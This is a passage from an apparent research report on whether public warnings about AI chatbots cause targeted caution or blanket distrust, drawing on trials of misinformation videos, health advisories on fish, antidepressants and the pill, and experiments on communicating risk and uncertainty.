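Biddlestone and colleagues acknowledge the errors on neutral posts and suggest that wrong options in the list, such as "Appeal to conflict", confused people because the videos had not explained them. But the control group saw the same options and made fewer of these mistakes. A simpler explanation is that people who had just learned a name for a trick went looking for it.

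It isn't clear how much harm this does. People who watched the videos were slightly more willing to share neutral posts, which would be unlikely if they had come to distrust those posts. They may have treated the list as a quiz about techniques. Moonshot's statement that the videos did not make people distrustful of accurate information fits the ratings and the answers about sharing, but not the labels.

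The surveys also suggest that people remember little of a big campaign. After watching a video, participants were asked whether they had seen it or another from the same campaign in the past three months. Only about 3% said yes, although most of the sample lived in countries where the paid advertisements had run and where Moonshot reported reaching its entire target audience on YouTube. Those who said yes were more confident that they could detect manipulation, but generally worse at it.

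### A quiz about AI pictures

None of these campaigns was about AI. The trial closest to a warning about AI took place at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, invited subscribers and some website visitors to take a short quiz in February and March 2025. The 17,199 participants each got one of two versions at random. In one, they tried to identify which pictures in three pairs were made with AI. In the other, they said which countries similar pictures had been taken in.

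The AI quiz was meant to be discouraging. People got 28% of the answers right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, compared with 88% on the other quiz. Afterwards, those who had taken the AI quiz were 0.31 standard deviations more worried about disinformation, and their trust in each of the six sources in the survey was lower by roughly 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations. Trust in the newspaper itself fell about as much as trust in X and the tabloid Bild, even though nearly everyone in the sample trusted the newspaper and few trusted the other two.

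In the questionnaire answers, the quiz produced slight blanket scepticism. But the researchers also tracked what about 6,000 of these people did on the newspaper's website. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited it about 2.5% more often than the others, though the difference had faded by the second week. Five months later, the share who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher among those who had taken the quiz, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

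Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If AI makes all news harder to trust, but a careful newspaper can protect its readers from part of the problem, the newspaper becomes more valuable compared with other sources, so people can use it more even if they trust it a little less.

Trust and reliance can differ. A survey after a campaign about chatbots might show lower trust in everything, including official websites, even though people were opening those websites more often. The increased use of official websites would be a useful result, but the campaign would look like a failure if judged only on the survey.

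The finding may not extend to people without a news source they already trust, who might just become more doubtful. About 94% of the participants already subscribed to the newspaper, so they had a reliable source to turn to. The extra visits came from heavy readers, and light readers did not change their habits. The researchers did not test whether participants got better at telling true news from false. In February 2026, a survey of a different sample found no remaining difference in worry or trust, so the change in attitudes was temporary, even though the retention effect had lasted for months.

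The content of the message may matter too. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* describes two experiments in which reading news coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less but print news more. Most such coverage blames social media, which gives readers a reason to treat the two differently. The quiz only showed people that they could be fooled, and trust fell everywhere. This suggests that campaigns about AI should name the kinds of questions chatbots answer badly and say where to go instead.

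### What a trial of an AI campaign would need

Besides the Danish and Luxembourg campaigns described earlier, the Columbia Journalism Review ran an awareness campaign about AI-made images. Campante and colleagues cite its figures that 34 million such images are made each day and that 76% of American news users cannot spot them. These figures might persuade people to be careful, but they do not help them judge whether a particular picture is real.

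An evaluation of a campaign like the Danish one would have to test people on correct AI answers as well as incorrect ones. Data on reach, clicks and recall, or surveys of trust, cannot replace that test.

An evaluator can still measure a group's judgement on a platform that allows only one question per person. The evaluator can randomly show half of the people a right AI answer and the other half a wrong one, and ask each person whether they would act on it. The shares who say yes in each half give H and F, and so d′ and c, for the whole group but not for any individual. The evaluator would do the same with people who were not shown the campaign. To avoid the problem on Instagram, the comparison should include everyone randomly assigned to receive the message, whether or not they watched it.

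The effects are small, so measuring them takes many answers. If around half of people accept the answer, a trial needs about 17,000 people in each of its four groups, or about 70,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1.5 percentage points in either share. That is a lot for a university study, but Moonshot's live surveys had between 57,541 and 91,615 participants in each of four countries. Detecting a change of five points would take only about 6,300 people in total.

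Moonshot argues that slight improvements add up when millions of people see a message, and the same is true of slight damage.

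## What populations did after health warnings

Advertising trials rarely show what people do afterwards. Behaviour after health warnings is better recorded, because shops log what families buy, clinics log whom they treat, and governments count abortions and deaths. Those records can show whether people avoid only what a warning names or the whole category it belongs to. Avoiding the whole category would be a sign of blanket scepticism. But authorities usually warn a whole country at once, so researchers have no unwarned group for comparison and have to work out what else changed at the same time.

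### Mercury in fish

Nearly all fish contain some mercury, which can harm the developing nervous system of a fetus or small child. Large predators such as swordfish and shark contain the most. Fish is also the main dietary source of omega-3 fatty acids, which help the brain develop. The best response to the risk is therefore to switch to fish with less mercury without eating less fish overall.

In January 2001, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued advice on eating fish for pregnant and nursing women, women who might become pregnant, and young children. The agency told them to avoid several large species, choose a variety of other fish, and eat no more than 12 ounces (340 grams) a week in total.

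Oken, Kleinman and colleagues (2003), in *Decline in fish consumption among pregnant women after a national mercury advisory*, analysed diet questionnaires from 2,235 pregnant women in eastern Massachusetts. The women's fish consumption fell by about 1.4 servings a month (95% interval 0.7 to 2.0) between December 2000 and April 2001 and kept falling until the study ended in early 2002. They ate less tuna, dark-meat fish and white-meat fish, but as much shellfish as before. The study had no comparison group, so something else, such as a rise in fish prices, could have caused some of the fall.

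Shimshack and Ward (2010), in *Mercury Advisories and Household Health Trade-offs*, studied 14,821 American households that scanned the barcodes of all the packaged fish they bought from 2000 to 2002. They calculated how much mercury and omega-3 each product contained. They then compared households that had a pregnant woman or a child under six with households that had no children or pregnant women. The second group faced the same prices and advertising but had no reason to follow the mercury advice.

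By 2002, the targeted households were eating 21% less fish than expected from the trend in the other households (90% interval 11% to 34%). Their mercury intake was 17% lower, but their omega-3 intake was 21% lower. Consumption of white tuna, which has the most mercury of the commonly eaten kinds, fell least, by 14%, compared with 17.5% for shrimp, 17.9% for pollock, 19.5% for light tuna and 27.9% for salmon. These differences could be due to chance, so families may have cut back on all species about equally.

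People ate less fish partly because the FDA had set a limit that covered all fish, but only about 5% of the households in the sample had been above it. Among the people the warning targeted, the number above the limit roughly halved, while the number who ate almost no fish rose by nearly 60%. Households without a college graduate did worst, because their omega-3 intake fell by about 20% while their mercury intake hardly changed.

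Shimshack and Ward put these changes into an existing model of the health effects. Their central estimate is that the advice did slightly more harm than good, although it would have done a lot of good if families had replaced high-mercury fish with other fish.

The main alternative explanation is that something else led young families to buy less fish in those years. Shimshack and Ward checked their method on separate data about canned fish. The method correctly predicted families' purchases in each year before the FDA issued its advice, and overestimated them only afterward. Their main data covered only packaged fish eaten at home, which is well under half of the fish Americans eat.

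However, *Which Fish Should I Eat?*, a review of research on how people choose fish, notes that national survey data show blood mercury falling between 1999 and 2004 without any fall in fish consumption. The researchers who analysed those data speculated that people were choosing species more carefully, but the cause is unclear. The targeted households bought less than 5% of the fish eaten in the United States, so national figures could miss changes in their behaviour.

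### Naming the fish to eat

In 2004, the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rewrote the advice on mercury in fish. The EPA's *Fish Consumption Advisories* page lists shrimp, canned light tuna, salmon, pollock and catfish as lower in mercury, and shark, swordfish, tilefish and king mackerel as fish to avoid. After the first warning, families had cut back on at least four of the five lower-mercury fish.

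The new text still limited pregnant women to two servings of fish a week, while maternal health organisations recommended at least two. Oken told NIEHS, the US environmental health institute, that there had been "ongoing confusion among women about what they should be eating". There is little evidence on whether the new text worked better than the old, and *A review of guidance on fish consumption in pregnancy* found very little research on the effect of any such guidelines.

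A Maine brochure on eating fish is a better test of advice that names good choices. From April 2000, doctors' offices and a nutrition programme for mothers gave it to women at their first prenatal visit. Its designers had tested drafts on new mothers and women of childbearing age. It covered shop-bought and locally caught fish, steered women from white tuna to light tuna, and reminded them that fish is good for them. Teisl, Fromberg and colleagues surveyed 769 women who had recently given birth, 31% of whom had read the brochure (*Measuring the impact of Maine's 'Safe Eating Guidelines'*, 2010).

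| | Read the brochure | Did not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the kinds of fish they ate during pregnancy | 30% | 14% |
| Light tuna, meals a month in late pregnancy | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| White tuna, meals a month in late pregnancy | 1.17 | 1.28 |
| Thought fish was good for the fetus | 58% | 45% |
| Change in total fish eaten during pregnancy (−2 is "a lot less", +2 "a lot more") | −0.96 | −0.43 |

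Pregnant women who read the fish warning were about twice as likely to switch species, and tended to switch to safer ones. They also ate less fish overall, which Teisl and colleagues call an undesired effect, but they ate more again after the birth. Women who had heard from other sources that fish was bad for the baby were still eating less after the birth. The specific warning seems to have made women cautious while there was a risk, whereas the vaguer messages kept them cautious after it had passed.

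The women chose whether to read the brochure, and those who did were older, better educated and had learned more from other sources about fish. Teisl and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for how careful a person is by nature. The difference in white tuna became statistically significant only after adjustment. Two of the four researchers worked for the state agency responsible for the brochure.

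Surveys like this also rely on self-reports. *Frequency of consumption of different fish, crustacean and mollusc species* covers Cyprus and Portugal, which had recently updated their advice on eating fish. Among fish eaters who had heard of the new advice, 55% said it had changed what they ate. Yet those who had heard of it were somewhat more likely than those who had not to eat the species with the most mercury at least three times a week. Heavy fish eaters may be more likely to notice such advice, but people's own accounts of having changed are weak evidence.

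In 2003, mercury in the cord blood of newborns in Bermuda was above the level linked to harm in children. Health officials advised pregnant women to replace high-mercury fish such as swordfish with fish low in mercury and rich in omega-3, such as anchovies. Pirkle, Peek-Ball and colleagues (2015) report in *Examining the Impact of a Public Health Message on Fish Consumption* that mercury in pregnant women's blood later fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. The study had no comparison group, so the messages may explain only part of the drop.

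### Antidepressants and young people

In 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might cause suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. From 2005 it required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. The FDA wanted doctors to watch new patients closely, ideally seeing them every week for the first month.

According to *Suicide in pediatrics*, the evidence came from 24 trials with about 4,400 young patients. Suicidal thoughts arose in about 4% of those taking antidepressants and 2% of those taking a placebo, and nobody died by suicide. A reporter could truthfully describe this as double the risk or as two more cases per hundred patients. Stephen Soumerai, a Harvard researcher who has studied the warnings for years, told NPR (2014) that many media reports exaggerated them.

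A Medical Xpress (2022) article by researchers critical of the FDA's warnings describes a study of 11 million young people on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes. After the warnings, their visits to doctors for all kinds of depression care fell suddenly by 30 to 40%. If people had avoided only the danger that the FDA described, monitoring would have increased and treatment would have stayed about the same. Young people and their families seem to have avoided depression care in general, although the warning was about drugs.

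In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. The Hospitalist gives the ranges of decline as 20–40% for depression visits and 20–50% for antidepressant use. The only study that measured monitoring found no evidence of an increase. Soumerai and colleagues also report marked increases in suicide deaths and in psychiatric drug poisonings, which they use as a proxy for suicide attempts.

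The fall in treatment is fairly well supported, although it looks much larger as a relative change than in percentage points. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used the health records of more than seven million people, and NPR reported its result as a 31% drop among adolescents. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, point out that the share of young people taking the drugs changed by less than one percentage point. Both figures can be right, because only a few in every hundred took them. *Long-Run Trends in Antidepressant Use Among Youths* (2017) used survey data on 75,819 children and found a fall of half a percentage point, from about 2.3%. By 2009 the rate had returned to its 2003 level, although the boxed warning was still in place.

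The same study found that the fall was statistically significant among children with milder problems but not among those with severe ones. The researchers took this to mean that families and doctors had weighed the risks sensibly, but the evidence for such a targeted response is thin. The two estimated effects were similar (−0.16 and −0.10 on the model's scale, each with a standard error of 0.06 or 0.07), and the severe group was less than a quarter the size of the other. The data are compatible with an equal response in both groups.

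Reduced marketing is another possible cause. *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) reports that manufacturers cut spending on antidepressant promotion by about 35% between 2004 and 2006, as popular brands lost their patents. It also reports that prescribing fell in every age group up to 54, which a warning about children would not explain. However, *Long-Run Trends in Antidepressant Use Among Youths* found that use among adults rose. The spending cuts probably explain some of the fall in prescriptions, but it is harder to see why they would make young people with depression stop visiting doctors.

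The claim that the warnings led to more suicides is much weaker. Lu and colleagues found more drug poisonings but no change in completed suicides at any age. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson objected in PsychiatryOnline (2014) that most suicide attempts by young people don't involve psychiatric drugs and most poisonings with those drugs aren't suicide attempts. Stone and colleagues add that suicide rates fell as prescribing fell. Between 2004 and 2007, the rate dropped by 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 30% among those aged 15 to 19. But their own table shows that rates were unusually high in 2004, and the drops from 2003 are only about 5% and 8%. Suicide is so rare at those ages that either side can choose a starting year that supports its argument.

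The long-term trends don't suggest that the warnings caused a lasting rise in suicide either. Stone and colleagues report that antidepressant prescriptions for 12- to 17-year-olds rose by 43% between 2016 and 2022, with similar trends for boys and girls. Yet suicide rates among boys fell sharply after 2018, while those among the youngest girls kept rising.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Mosholder and Hammad helped prepare the evidence behind the original warning, and Soumerai co-authored the study by Lu and colleagues. They also disagree about how much the drugs help. Stone and colleagues say that about 85% of trial participants with major depression get no more benefit from an antidepressant than from a placebo, and that the benefit for children is smaller. If so, families who avoided the drugs lost little, though those who also avoided psychotherapy may have lost more. Whether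 a warning about AI does more good than harm also depends on how much people lose by heeding it, but AI's accuracy is easier to measure than an antidepressant's benefit.

In October 2026, the British medicines regulator MHRA (2026) announced a similar boxed warning for antidepressant leaflets and a card for patients to keep. To avoid the same reaction, it said the aim was "not to discourage use" and told patients not to stop taking the drugs without speaking to a health professional. From 2027, patients will also receive a leaflet on risks and benefits at the first appointment where they discuss the drugs. It is too early to know how people will respond.

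### The 1995 pill scare

In October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned doctors that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contained newer hormones, roughly doubled the risk of a blood clot in a vein compared with older pills. Newspapers reported the doubling. The risk was about 1 in 7,000 women a year on older pills and about 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. Women could switch to an older pill, and pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either kind.

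Many women seem to have stopped taking any pill. The number of abortions in England and Wales had fallen every year since 1990, but in 1996 it rose by about 9%, or 13,000. The timing fits the scare well. But the scare cannot have been the only cause, because the number kept rising for two more years, when the scare was no longer news.

The pill warning suggests that telling people about a safe alternative is not always enough. These women had one, but getting it meant seeing a doctor for a new prescription, while stopping took no effort. In Maine, by contrast, the light tuna was probably on the same shelf as the white. The antidepressant warning had the same weakness as the pill warning, because weekly check-ups take more of a doctor's time than not prescribing.

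### A campaign that asked people to act sooner

Other campaigns try to make people more alert to a danger. In 2012, England's Be Clear on Cancer campaign asked people who had been coughing for three weeks or more to see their doctor. Compared with the same months of the previous year, urgent referrals for suspected lung cancer rose by about a third, and lung cancer diagnoses rose by about 9%, or roughly 700 people. Doctors caught about 17% of cases of the most common type at the earliest stage, up from about 14%.

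Most of the additional people referred didn't have cancer. They had an anxious wait and a scan, and they took up appointments that other patients could have used. The comparison was with a single earlier year, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation, such as a bad winter for coughs.

In signal detection terms, the campaign may only have lowered the threshold at which people went to the doctor, so that more people came forward both with and without cancer. That was probably still worthwhile, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. The equivalent for AI would be a campaign telling people to ring a doctor about chest pain whatever a chatbot says.

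### What made responses targeted

People in Maine and Bermuda came closest to avoiding only the risky fish. Officials there named fish to eat as well as fish to avoid, and women could apply the advice in a shop by reading a label. In 2001 the FDA also told people to choose "a variety of other kinds" of fish, and news reports generally passed that on, but Shimshack and Ward found no sign that families followed this advice. It was much less specific than telling shoppers to buy "light tuna".

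Absolute numbers might have helped with the pill and with antidepressants, where the easiest thing to report was that a small risk had doubled. Neither case tests this, because nobody gave the absolute figures to half the population and withheld them from the rest. Trials that compare ways of presenting risk are better evidence.

Trust in the messenger probably mattered too. Women in Maine got the brochure from a clinic they already attended. Shimshack and Ward cite a survey in which many people who fished in New Jersey ignored advice about contaminated catches because they distrusted the government. Most people learned of the pill and antidepressant risks from news coverage that was alarming but included little of the advice. But people who attend a trusted clinic are also already paying attention, so the effects of trust and motivation are hard to separate in these cases.

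None of these cases varied one feature alone. Naming an alternative that people can easily get has the best support, because it distinguishes Maine's result from those of the FDA's first fish advice and the pill scare. But the evidence comes from only a few places, and the studies vary widely in quality.

### Warnings about something that changes

All these warnings were about fairly stable facts. Swordfish will have as much mercury next year as it does now, so a person who learns to avoid it has learned something lasting. But a chatbot that gives wrong answers about official fees in spring may give right ones by autumn.

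Health research suggests that people are slow to take in good news. Shimshack and Ward cite a study of contaminated milk in Hawaii, in which shoppers reacted much more strongly to reports of the contamination than to later reports that it was over. If the same is true of AI, a campaign that says "these answers are now reliable" would only partly reverse the effect of an earlier one that said "don't trust these answers". The organisers would have to count the remaining distrust as a harm caused by the original warning.

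Regulators can withdraw a warning when the evidence changes. Regulation (2026) describes how the FDA removed a different boxed warning in 2016, about psychiatric side effects of bupropion, a drug that helps people stop smoking. A large trial had found that these side effects were no more common with bupropion than with a placebo or nicotine replacement. Removing the warning required a regulator with a duty to review it and a trial large enough to settle the question. Nobody has a comparable duty to review a poster about AI, and by the time a large trial of a chatbot is complete, its makers may have replaced the model.

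Reactions can also fade without any new evidence, as they did with antidepressants in the United States. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* reports a similar pattern in the Netherlands and Britain from 2000 to 2010. Use of SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, changed when media coverage was intense, but the changes were temporary and use doubled over the decade. The effect of a warning about AI might likewise fade just as systems improved, but only by luck. It could also fade while they were still unreliable, or last long after they had become reliable.

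The health cases suggest that a campaign can limit the damage by telling people where else to find an answer. Advice to check official fees on the government's website will do little harm once chatbots get fees right, because the website will still be correct and opening it takes a minute. If a campaign only tells people to distrust AI, some will go without an answer, like the families who gave up fish altogether, and they will lose more as the answers improve.

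## Trials of giving people numbers and stating uncertainty

The warnings about fish, the pill and antidepressants alerted people to dangers, but few learned how large those dangers were, and many avoided more than they needed to. Researchers in medicine, journalism and weather forecasting have tested messages that give the size of a risk or the reliability of a figure. If such messages work, people's beliefs should end up near the right value, whether they started above or below it.

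### Decision aids

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for people choosing a treatment or screening test. It sets out the options, gives the evidence on their benefits and harms, and helps people work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) is the latest review of these aids by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. It covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

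In 25 trials, people who received an aid were 1.94 times as likely (95% interval 1.61 to 2.34) to judge their risks accurately as people who received usual care, which could mean general information or nothing. Across 107 trials, they also scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge. Regret about decisions did not differ between the groups. The reviewers rated this evidence as highly certain, although most of the trials reported too little to show whether participants knew which group they were in.

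A ratio of 1.94 could mean that the share of people judging their risk accurately rose from 20% to 39%, or from 45% to 87%. *Why Breast Cancer Risk by the Numbers Is Not Enough* gives the actual shares for one aid, which 34 women in New York tried. The share who judged their breast cancer risk accurately rose from 52% to 70%, and from 46% to 70% among women who were poor with numbers. The study had no control group, and it was so small that the overall rise could be chance. But the women's average estimate of their five-year risk fell from 10.4% to 5.3%, so the aid mostly corrected excessive fear, which a general warning can't do.

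### Absolute risk and natural frequencies

An absolute risk is the chance that something will happen, and a relative risk compares two such chances. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, quotes an estimate that 1.25% of smokers get lung cancer, compared with 0.22% of non-smokers. The relative risk is nearly six, and the absolute difference is about ten more cases among 1,000 smokers than among 1,000 non-smokers.

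Relative risks mislead because they leave out the starting point. If a company says its new chatbot makes half as many errors, wrong answers may have fallen from 20 in 100 to 10, which should change how people use it, or from 2 in 100 to 1, which few people would notice. The doubled risk in the pill scare also left out the starting point. LeClerc notes that relative figures can make people overcautious, but also that an absolute risk of 1.25% hardly sounds dangerous. Giving both counts out of the same total avoids both problems, as in 125 lung cancer cases in 10,000 smokers and 22 in 10,000 non-smokers.

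Counts like these are called natural frequencies when they keep people in the groups they came from. Suppose that 1% of women who go for routine breast screening have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. Most people find it hard to say how likely a woman with a positive test is to have cancer. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* converts the percentages into counts:

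- Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive.
- The other 9,900 don't have cancer, and about 950 of them test positive.
- So 1,030 women test positive, and 80 of them, or about 7.8%, have cancer.

*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists. Only 21% could work out this probability from percentages, but 87% could after they learned to convert percentages into natural frequencies.

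The same conversion shows how often a reader's suspicion of an AI answer is justified. Before the invented poster campaign described earlier, people rejected 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If a system is right 60% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers they reject 60 right ones and 160 wrong ones, so their suspicion is justified about three times in four. If the system is right 98% of the time, they reject 98 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so their suspicion is justified about one time in 13. Readers can allow for this if they know how often the system is right, but the warning "AI can make mistakes" doesn't include that figure.

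Natural frequencies help less when people get no training. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems from natural frequencies, compared with 4% from probabilities. In the paper's own study, many people turned the counts back into percentages and then failed to solve the problem.

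### A range or a hedge

Officials and scientists often fear that people will trust them less if they admit that a figure is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, some people read only a figure, for example that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

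Over the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the hedge lowered it by 0.55. The hedge also lowered trust in the people who produced the number, by 0.21, while the range hardly affected trust in them. Both messages described the same uncertainty, but only the range showed that the margin was small, about 5% either way. Like the hedge, the warning "AI can make mistakes" gives no margin.

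The range lowered trust less than the verbal hedge did, but people took in little of the information it gave. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range's width and changed the hedge to say the figure could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. The size of the uncertainty did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was, and its effect on trust was small and inconsistent. The researchers suggest that readers had nothing to compare the range with. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution. A public figure for AI reliability would therefore need a comparison, such as how often a pharmacist or an official website is right.

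The BBC test took place in October 2019, in a real article on the British labour market. Readers were randomly assigned to read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, the range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not significantly change trust in the number or in the statisticians. The result supports publishing ranges on a news site, but it doesn't show how much the explicit hedge would harm trust there, because no version included it.

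*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Giving the range, 10% to 34%, lowered trust in the number by 0.11 standard deviations, and the hedge lowered it by 0.19. The hedge again lowered trust more, but the difference was much smaller than in the original experiments. Only the hedge reduced trust in the source, and only slightly. In a second study of 2,309 people in Britain, the hedge lowered trust in figures for COVID-19 deaths, but the range did not. Neither message raised trust in either study.

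The range's small effect on trust is good news for a statistics office that wants to be honest without losing its audience, but it may not be good for calibration. A range of 10% to 34% means the true figure could be twice the headline figure of 17%, so people who trust the range almost as much as 17% alone may be trusting it too much.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, ran experiments with 600 and 1,001 Americans on COVID-19 vaccines and extreme weather. Telling people that the evidence was uncertain, and why, lowered trust when the evidence fitted their beliefs and raised it when the evidence contradicted them. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern for immigration figures, perhaps because their messages were less controversial.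 If the pattern extends to AI, people who distrust chatbots might more readily accept a favourable accuracy figure if its uncertainty is stated.

### Probability forecasts and the cry-wolf effect

Unlike trust ratings, weather experiments show whether people make better decisions, because researchers can calculate the best decision for every forecast. LeClerc, working with the psychologist Susan Joslyn at the University of Washington, had students play a manager who decides each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. The students played for 120 virtual nights, learned the actual temperature after each decision and could win a little real money.

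Everyone saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of frost, as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100, and others saw advice on whether to salt. The table gives results for the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

| Forecast | Average expected loss per night, compared with the best decisions | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
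| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

Students who knew the chance of frost salted on 77% of the nights when salting was worthwhile and 16% of the nights when it was not, compared with 70% and 26% for the other students. If these shares are treated like acceptance rates, d′ rises from about 1.17 to 1.73 while the threshold barely moves, so unlike a general warning, the numbers improved discrimination.

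The numbers did not help in every case. Only two of the 155 students who saw the chance of frost and later described their strategy had weighed the cost of salting against the penalty. Many ignored chances of around 20%, which seemed low but were high enough to justify salting. In that range, students without the numbers did better. In a later experiment, people given both the number and advice made fewer mistakes than people given only the temperature. A campaign might pair a figure with a rule, such as "wrong about one time in ten, so check anything that would cost you more than £50".

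Advice on its own failed because of the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms. On average, the students stopped following the advice after about three nights. The advice was good, but because a frost was so expensive, it recommended salting on many nights that turned out mild. In one block of 60 nights, 25 of its 42 recommendations to salt were false alarms. Telling people to "always double-check" a chatbot would have the same problem. If the chatbot is right 98% of the time, 49 checks out of 50 will find nothing wrong, and people will probably stop checking even when the stakes justify it.

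LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, then varied how readily the advice recommended salting, so that 53% to 68% of its recommendations were false alarms, depending on the group. Trust was lowest in the group with the most false alarms. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to decisions or compliance. The most reluctant advice missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students followed it no more often than expected by chance. Adding the chance of frost to the advice improved decisions and compliance. Even the lowest false-alarm rate was above half, so the experiment can't show how people react when false alarms are rare.

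Numbers therefore seem to preserve some trust after false alarms, perhaps because a mild night does not contradict a 30% chance of frost. But when the less accurate forecasts came first, students who saw the chance of frost did no better than the others. Their trust recovered only partly when the forecasts improved, to 2.36 out of 5, compared with 2.86 among students who had started with the better forecasts. People who first used chatbots when they made more mistakes may likewise be slow to believe a better figure.

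Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. LeClerc cites research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily before a hurricane would evacuate again, and other research in which residents gave earlier false alarms as a reason to stay. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that numbers protected a forecaster's credibility better than words only after inaccurate forecasts of low probability, and that words did better after accurate ones.

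### What a mass message would lose

Many people would not understand the numbers. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025), Americans and Norwegians read about a trial of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Between 21% and 36% of those who saw a margin of error understood what it implied, compared with at most 4% of those who did not see one. In focus groups described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a similar range confused less-educated women and lowered their trust. In Holst and colleagues' trials, plain wording about how certain the evidence was helped more people than technical wording did, so a campaign would probably need both words and simple counts.

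The students who salted roads also had a separate probability for each night. Announcing one figure for AI would be like forecasting only the average chance of frost for the whole winter. The single figure would hide, for example, the gap between the invented chatbot's answers on grammar and on fees. A campaign could publish separate figures for a few kinds of question, but readers would then have to recognise which kind they were asking.

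A decision aid gives people information when they have a choice to make and can use it. Most people who see a poster about AI have no question in mind, and may have forgotten the figure by the time they have one. The students also found out every morning whether they had been right, but a person who acts on a chatbot's answer may never find out. A confidence figure beside each AI answer would reach people at the right time, but a public campaign cannot supply one.

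### What a published figure would require

The chances of frost given in the road-salting experiments were well calibrated. When the forecast gave a chance of 10% to 16%, freezing temperatures followed about 11% of the time. Before publishing an equivalent figure for AI, an organisation would need to know how often the answers are right on the questions people ask, in the way they ask them. A score on exam questions would not be enough. Someone would also have to decide whether an accurate answer with an important omission counts as right, and how many of the errors would do serious harm.

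A campaign would have to say which system and version the figure applies to, and whether that system could search the web. Measuring a success rate of about 90% to within two percentage points takes roughly 900 checked answers. Covering 20 kinds of question and five systems would take about 90,000 answers, each checked by someone who knows the correct answer.

A campaign that gives people an error rate would soon need repeating. If errors halve every year, a system that is wrong 10 times in 100 will be wrong about 7 times in 100 after six months. Organisers should therefore print the date beside the figure and say they expect it to change. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) supports this advice. When vaccines turned out to be less effective than an announcement had said, people lost less trust in the government's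 representative if the announcement had admitted uncertainty. That announcement combined a range with an explanation, so the trial cannot show which helped.

That trial tested bad news, but changes in AI reliability may often be good news. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, knew of no research on how repeated statements of uncertainty affect trust over time. Nobody seems to have tested a campaign that revises its figures every few months.

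## Experiments that warn or teach people about AI advice

The evidence so far comes mostly from news, health and weather. Fewer researchers have warned or taught people about AI itself and then observed whether they followed an AI system's answers.

### A short text about ChatGPT

Estonia plans to bring AI into its secondary schools. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether a few minutes of reading could prepare pupils to use it. In October 2024 they randomly assigned final-year pupils to read either a control text or a short lesson. The control text briefly introduced ChatGPT and mostly listed its strengths. The lesson began with the same introduction, then explained how a language model predicts the next word, how to write a good prompt, and how ChatGPT fails. It showed screenshots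 of real mistakes, including invented facts, and warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong. On average, pupils spent 4.3 minutes on the lesson and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

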